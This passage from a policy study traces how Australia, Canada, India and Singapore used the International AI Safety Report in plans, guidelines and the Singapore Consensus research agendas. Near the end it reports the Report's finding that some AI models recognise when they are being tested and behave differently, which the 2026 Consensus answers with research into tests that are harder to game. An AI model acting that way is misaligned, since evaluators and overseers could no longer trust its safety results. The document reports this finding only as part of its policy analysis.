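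Reynolds argues that Britain is too small a market to impose conditions on American companies. He could believe this even if he accepted every finding in the 2026 edition of the Report, or in a much more alarming one. Whether he is right depends on how those companies would respond to a British law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice, which is some evidence against him, although the EU is a much larger market.

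## Policy documents in Australia, Canada, India and Singapore

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of Australia, Canada and Singapore said they intended to use assessments such as the Report to guide their policies. India did not sign that statement, but all four governments each nominated an expert to the panel that comments on the Report's drafts. Officials in each country could therefore consult someone who knew the text well.

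A government could act on such an intention by republishing the Report's findings, borrowing its list of risks, citing it as a reason to set up a new institution, or basing a requirement on it. Australia has mostly republished the findings. The most interesting case of borrowing is India's guidelines, which do not name the Report.

### Australia

Australia's industry department has a web page on each full edition and each Key Update. Its page on the 2026 edition summarises the findings under the Report's three groups of risks and names the Australians involved. Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, sat on the advisory panel, and four Australian organisations contributed, including the Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors Policy. Panel members are supposed to promote the Report in their own countries, which is roughly what the page does.

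The summary is slightly more forceful than the Report. The department notes that the Report makes no policy recommendations, but concludes that uncertainty about the future "highlights a further need" for policymakers and others to adopt risk management practices. The summary also gives labour market risks as an example of growing evidence of real-world harm, although the 2026 edition found no effect on overall employment. The page is dated 3 February 2025, a year too early, which could mislead anyone checking the timing of Australian policies against it.

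The Australian government's main policy text is the *National AI Plan*, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources in December 2025. Its safety chapter mentions the Report once, in a passage about Australia's work with other countries. It states that involvement in the Report "lets us offer evidence and insights" to global efforts to prevent harm from AI. The department presents the Report as something Australia contributes to, and does not mention anything Australia learned from it. The plan's reference list omits the Report, so a database built only from reference lists would miss the citation.

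The same chapter says Australia needs an AI Safety Institute because ministers and regulators need technical advice to keep up with a fast-moving technology. The government had announced the institute on 25 November 2025, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. The department did not cite the Report there, though it would have supported the argument well. To describe the institute's work, the department distinguished "upstream AI risks", which arise from a model's capabilities and training, from "downstream AI harms", which people experience when someone uses the system. Its officials chose these categories over the Report's three groups of risks, which they had to hand because the department had published a page on the 2025 edition in January 2025.

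Australia's international commitments are a better explanation for the new institute. Australia was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which started work in November 2024, but it had no dedicated institute of its own for the first year.

Australia's AI Safety Institute states on its website that engagement with the network and the Report helps Australia remain "informed, credible and connected". The word "credible" fits Boswell's legitimising function, because a new organisation gains standing by association with a respected one. "Informed" suggests that staff learn from the Report, which is plausible. CSIRO, where Zhu works, is one of the institute's technical partners, so staff could easily learn about the findings without citing the Report.

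*Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), a government consultation paper from September 2024, proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report had come out four months earlier, so the proposal could have drawn on it. But by December 2025 the government had decided to rely on existing laws, most of which apply to any technology, and to leave each regulator responsible for its own field.

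Australia made this change while the evidence in the Report was getting stronger, and the known pressures on the government came from other sources. According to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, the government's consultation page attributed the new plan partly to feedback on the guardrails proposal, and the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended regulating AI only as a last resort. On the evidence dilemma, Australia moved from acting early towards waiting, and set up an institute to watch for signs that waiting had become dangerous. This is a defensible response to the Report's findings, but ministers do not seem to have based it on the Report.

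### Canada

Canada has closer ties to the Report than any country except the UK. It supplied the chair and part of the secretariat, and the government's Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer, sat on the advisory panel for the first two editions.

There is little evidence of how Canadian policymakers have used the International AI Safety Report. In February 2026, leaders of AI policy organisations with links to government met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the 2026 edition. Some argued that Canada could lead a group of "middle powers" in setting limits on AI, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. British diplomats were therefore helping to promote a report that their government had commissioned, even in the chair's own country.

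Three committees of Canada's Parliament have had opportunities to use the Report. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2026) questioned Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, two days after the 2026 edition came out. The Commons industry committee finished its hearings on AI in June and planned to report in the autumn, as Giuliani writes for Mines Action Canada. A Senate committee has had permission to study AI since October 2025. This timing alone is weak evidence that the committees used the Report. Canadian legislators could also cite it less often because Bengio is Canadian and they can invite him to answer questions in person.

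### India

The Indian government released *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) on 5 November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee that wrote it. He had also been India's nominee on the advisory panel for the Report's interim and 2025 editions, so one would expect this document, more than any other, to mention the Report.

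None of the 51 notes in the guidelines cites the Report. On subjects that the Report covers, the committee cited other sources: a survey of AI researchers on when AI might outperform people, a RAND study on loss of control, and an unpublished paper that Ravindran co-wrote on reporting AI incidents.

The Report's categories probably still reached the guidelines through a think tank. A year earlier, the Carnegie India paper *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) had proposed five categories of risk for Indian regulators to study. The committee, which Amlan Mohanty had by then joined, adopted all five, cited the paper and added national security as a sixth.

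Mohanty and Sahu had in turn used the interim edition. They took their definition of risk from a report by scientists led by Bengio, and in the next paragraph described how "a report commissioned by the UK government" divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Both descriptions fit the interim edition, the only one then available, but the main text does not name it in either place. A search for the Report's title would therefore find nothing here either.

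| Interim edition, May 2024 | Mohanty and Sahu, November 2024 | Guidelines, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Malicious uses | Malicious uses |
| Malfunctions: bias | Algorithmic discrimination | Bias and discrimination |
| Malfunctions: loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks, including market concentration and single points of failure | Systemic risks, from dependence on a few AI systems | Systemic risks, from market concentration, geopolitics and changes in regulation |
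| No separate category | Transparency failures | Transparency failures |
| No separate category | Only in a longer list of 13 risks | National security |

The row on systemic risks is the best evidence that Mohanty and Sahu borrowed from the interim edition. Their concern that critical sectors could come to depend on a few AI systems closely resembles that edition's section on single points of failure. They also used other sources, including a Massachusetts Institute of Technology collection of more than 700 AI risks, so the borrowing is likely but not certain. The guidelines almost certainly drew on their paper.

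The guidelines changed the Report's categories. They describe systemic risks as "disruptions in the AI value chain", meaning the chain of companies that build and supply AI, and list regulatory change as one cause. The Report used this category for harm to society from AI, but in the guidelines it also covers harm to the AI industry from new rules. The committee also left loss of control out of the short list of risks in its overview, although it devoted a later section to the subject.

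The new meaning suits India's preference for light regulation, which predates the Report. The government told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI, as Mohanty and Sahu recount. In March 2024 it told companies to get permission before deploying certain models, but it withdrew the instruction after sharp criticism. In the 2025 guidelines, the committee returned to the earlier position, concluding that existing laws could deal with many of the risks and that India did not need a separate AI law for now.

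One of the Indian committee's seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", under which responsible innovation should take priority over caution, other things being equal. This is close to the opposite of the precautionary principle in the EU's code of practice. The 2026 edition states that the advisory panel does not endorse any regulatory approach, so Ravindran could sit on the panel and chair the committee without contradicting himself.

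Mohanty and Sahu used the Report's definition of risk to argue for waiting. They reasoned that if risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, regulators need to gather evidence of harm before they can measure the risk. They also reported that many experts thought binding rules would be premature, partly because nobody had carried out a comprehensive risk assessment for India. The definition does not really favour either waiting or regulating, since a disaster that has never happened can still be severe enough to justify a rule. But the guidelines follow Mohanty and Sahu's reasoning, and the committee wants India's framework for assessing risk to rest on "empirical evidence of harm".

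Such evidence may arrive too late, which is half of the evidence dilemma. The committee partly addresses this by proposing a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations could report without fear of penalties, and by suggesting that some voluntary measures could become compulsory as the industry matures. California's working group had linked a similar proposal to the Report, but the Indian committee relied on other sources, including its members' own work.

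The guidelines also address loss of control, a subject central to the Report. The committee recommends that India "require human oversight and other safeguards" against it, especially in critical infrastructure. For automated trading, where people cannot react quickly enough, it suggests circuit breakers that stop the system. The RAND study is its source for the risk. The recommendation binds no one until a regulator adopts it. The government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), said that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". Mohanty described them more accurately when he told DW that they favour self-regulation and voluntary measures.

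The declaration from the summit India hosted in February 2026 also left out the Report. Indian officials seem to have felt little need to cite it in either document, even when one of the Report's advisers led the drafting.

### Singapore

Singapore has used the Report more openly than Australia, Canada or India. In April 2025, three months after the 2025 edition came out, Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the result and states that it "builds on" the Report.

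The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities credits the Report for its definition of general-purpose AI and the 2025 edition for inspiring its use of "defence in depth", in which several layers of protection make up for one another's failures. It divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The part on risk assessment begins by referring readers to the corresponding chapter of the Report.

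Unlike the Report, the Singapore Consensus makes recommendations. It calls for more investment in safety research and identifies work that competitors could share with little disadvantage to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus exchange information on aviation safety.

It is harder to say whether the research priorities would have been different without the Report. Song and colleagues also drew on more than a dozen other research agendas and frameworks, including ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the US standards agency NIST. Many of the same people worked on both projects. Bengio was on the committee that planned the Consensus, and Sören Mindermann, who worked on the Report, helped coordinate the writing. Two officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind much of the country's guidance on AI, also helped coordinate it. Denise Wong, also of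 IMDA and Singapore's nominee on the Report's panel, contributed to the Consensus.

Even so, the Report may have been useful as a neutral starting point. The participants included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Song and colleagues noted that specialists define the main terms in incompatible ways, so taking a definition from a text that experts from many countries had already reviewed would have avoided an argument. The contributors took part as individuals, which made agreement easier than at the summits.

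Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) no longer says that it builds on the Report, and describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement". It adds a fourth area of research, on how society can withstand harms that safeguards fail to prevent. The document attributes this expansion to the growing number of incidents involving misuse and malfunctions, and the first Consensus already contained a short section on societal resilience. The Report could also have influenced the change, since its 2026 edition had introduced a section on the same subject three months before the meeting.

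The 2026 Consensus uses the 2026 edition of the Report more specifically in a passage on safety tests. It cites the Report for the finding that some models can now tell when someone is testing them and behave differently as a result, which makes good results hard to trust. It then recommends research into tests that are harder to game and contain fewer clues that they are tests. The Report's finding clearly supports this recommendation, but the passage also cites several academic papers and an evaluation of one of Anthropic's Claude models by the testing organisation Apollo Research.

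Neither version of the Consensus sets any rules. Bengio and colleagues call the 2026 version "not a policy document", although parts of it come close to policy. They sort their priorities by policy area, from cyberattacks to child safety. They argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so developers also need stronger incentives to use them.

A companion report on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, comes closest to practical guidance. It sets out ten principles for organisations that build or use agents. For example, an agent should have no more access than it needs, and people should be able to trace its actions and interrupt it. The principles are drawn from developers' practices, academic research, and governance frameworks in the US, China, Singapore and the EU. The companion report is therefore better evidence of what companies and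 governments were already doing than of the Report's influence.

IMDA staff made up much of the 2026 secretariat, so ideas from either Consensus could easily enter Singapore's official guidance, but this would not make them legal duties. In its survey of other countries, the Indian committee described Singapore's approach as voluntary, with separate frameworks for different sectors and uses, so a company there could ignore guidance based on the Report without breaking the law.
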